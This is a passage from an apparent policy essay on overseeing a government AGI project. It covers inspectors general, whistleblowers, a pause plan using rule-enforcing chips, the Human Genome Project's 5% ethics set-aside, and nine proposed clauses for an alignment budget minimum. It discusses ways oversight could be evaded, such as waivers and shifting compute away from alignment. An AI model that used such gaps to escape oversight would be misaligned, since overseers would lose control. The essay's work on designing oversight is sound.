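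Presidents have also removed overseers. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, and that June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Journalists reported both within days, so the public would probably learn that a president had purged the board, but they might not learn what the board had been about to refuse.

The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and public versions with secret material removed come out within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks these reports could provide useful oversight, but they would be slow. If the project broke a rule just after one report, the public might wait eight months to read about it, well after the president's three months had ended. Members of Congress with clearances could act sooner if a whistleblower reached them. Current law protects contractors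 who report a "substantial and specific danger", and Hastings-Woodhouse would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

The president's belief might be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate body to track Chinese progress, because people building AGI have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, runs the Super Intelligence Force. If the Force took charge of an AGI project, he would be responsible both for judging how close China was to AGI and for beating China to it.

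She also wants a plan ready for when the US has to stop. American officials would tell China, show it evidence of the danger and seek a treaty. This gives a frightened president an alternative to racing on, but only if each country can check that the other has stopped. Chips that enforce agreed rules could make this possible, but their designers estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work, so a project would have to start on them well before it needed to pause.

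### The Human Genome Project's 5%

The Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost the United States about $3 billion. James Watson, who led it at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend a fixed share of the budget on studying the project's ethical, legal and social consequences. NIH began with about 3% and soon moved to 5%, while the Energy Department, the other federal funder, spent about 3%. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for NIH. Applied to the whole $3 billion, those percentages would be $90 million to $150 million.

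The money paid for studies of how patients understood genetic tests, and for a task force whose 1997 report called for closer oversight of testing. It also supported research on genetic discrimination by insurers and employers, a practice Congress restricted in 2008.

A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no reliable way to turn research into policy. Another objection was that the agency running the genome project also chose which critics to fund. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's advisory group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its independence and resources. Some critics saw the programme as a subsidy for ethicists. Others noted that its researchers mostly asked how society should adapt to the results and seldom asked whether the project should slow down.

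But the public project kept its share for ethics research during a race. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome faster, and the public project moved its target up from 2005 to 2003. The precedent is limited because the rival was an American company and the ethics research used few of the people or machines that the sequencers wanted. An alignment team would compete with capability researchers for the same chips and often the same staff.

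A share of 5% would also be too low for a merged AGI project. If each company spends 10%, as assumed earlier, a merged project with a safety mandate that spent 5% would do 1.2 times as much alignment work as one company, but only 0.4 times as much as all three combined. A merged project created to win a race would do 0.4 times as much as one company. The 5% share would be more useful for the Genesis Mission, where it would provide $250 million of the $5 billion budget, over 12 times what the US government has spent on alignment since 2023 by the strict count.

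### What an alignment set-aside would have to specify

OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team had a number but not much else. A set-aside for a state project would need at least the following clauses:

1. Only alignment research in the narrow sense counts. Cybersecurity, content filters and routine monitoring need their own budget. A panel outside the project decides doubtful cases.
2. The minimum applies separately to money, staff time, the work of AI agents and computing power.
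3. The project calculates it every quarter from current totals, not from the amount it had when the law passed.
4. Alignment researchers get each new model at least as early as capability researchers do.
5. A separate director controls the money and chips, and the head of the project cannot dismiss that director or borrow the staff.
6. Some of the money goes to researchers outside the project, including groups that doubt its methods.
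7. Only the president can waive the minimum, in writing and for a few days at a time. Congress learns of it within 48 hours, and the public learns that a waiver exists.
8. Auditors compare payroll and the computer system's own logs with the reported share, and publish the percentage.
9. If the project falls short, it cannot start its next large training run.

The second clause prevents an easy trick. If a project gave alignment 20% of its labour but only 5% of its computing power, then under Greenblatt's formula alignment would advance at

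0.20^0.55 × 0.05^0.45 ≈ 0.11

of the speed it would reach with the whole project's resources. With 20% of both, the figure would be 0.20. The project could report that it had met a 20% minimum for staff while alignment moved at about half the intended speed. The eighth clause has to rely on logs for a related reason: as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, inspectors cannot tell from a data centre's physical appearance what its chips are computing.

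*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists shortages of time, money, staff and computing power among the "extremely serious" ways that automated alignment research could fail. Even a strict set-aside would not provide time, which would still depend on the board or the president. It also could not make the research good, though the sixth clause would give sceptics the means to test it.

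The waiver clause matters most near the end of the project. MacAskill argues that countries should try to gain time after AI systems can do research, because far more labour will then be available for safety. Suppose a project has 1,000 researcher-equivalents for two years, AI agents then raise this to 100,000 for the last three months before superintelligence, and the safety share is 10% throughout. The project does 200 researcher-years of alignment work in the first two years and 2,500 in the last three months. A president who waived the minimum only for the last three months would cancel 93% of the alignment work, and even a one-week waiver would cancel about as much as the first two years had produced. The exact figures depend on how much a shortage of chips limits the agents. A president would also be most tempted to use a waiver at the end of the project, so Congress might allow waivers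 only before AI systems do most of the research.

Someone also has to enforce the rule against the president. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is a natural choice because only Congress can remove its head. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that because Congress can remove the office's head, that official cannot exercise executive power. The office could report that the project had fallen short, but could not order it to stop. It would also need to hire AI specialists.

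Congress would have to withhold money to stop the project from training. The multiyear contracts that the US-China commission recommended would make this harder, because the project could keep training on funds already committed. Congress could instead fund alignment several years in advance and large training runs one year at a time, after reading the audit. Each year's runs would then need a vote, though members who shared the president's fear of China could still approve them despite a bad audit.
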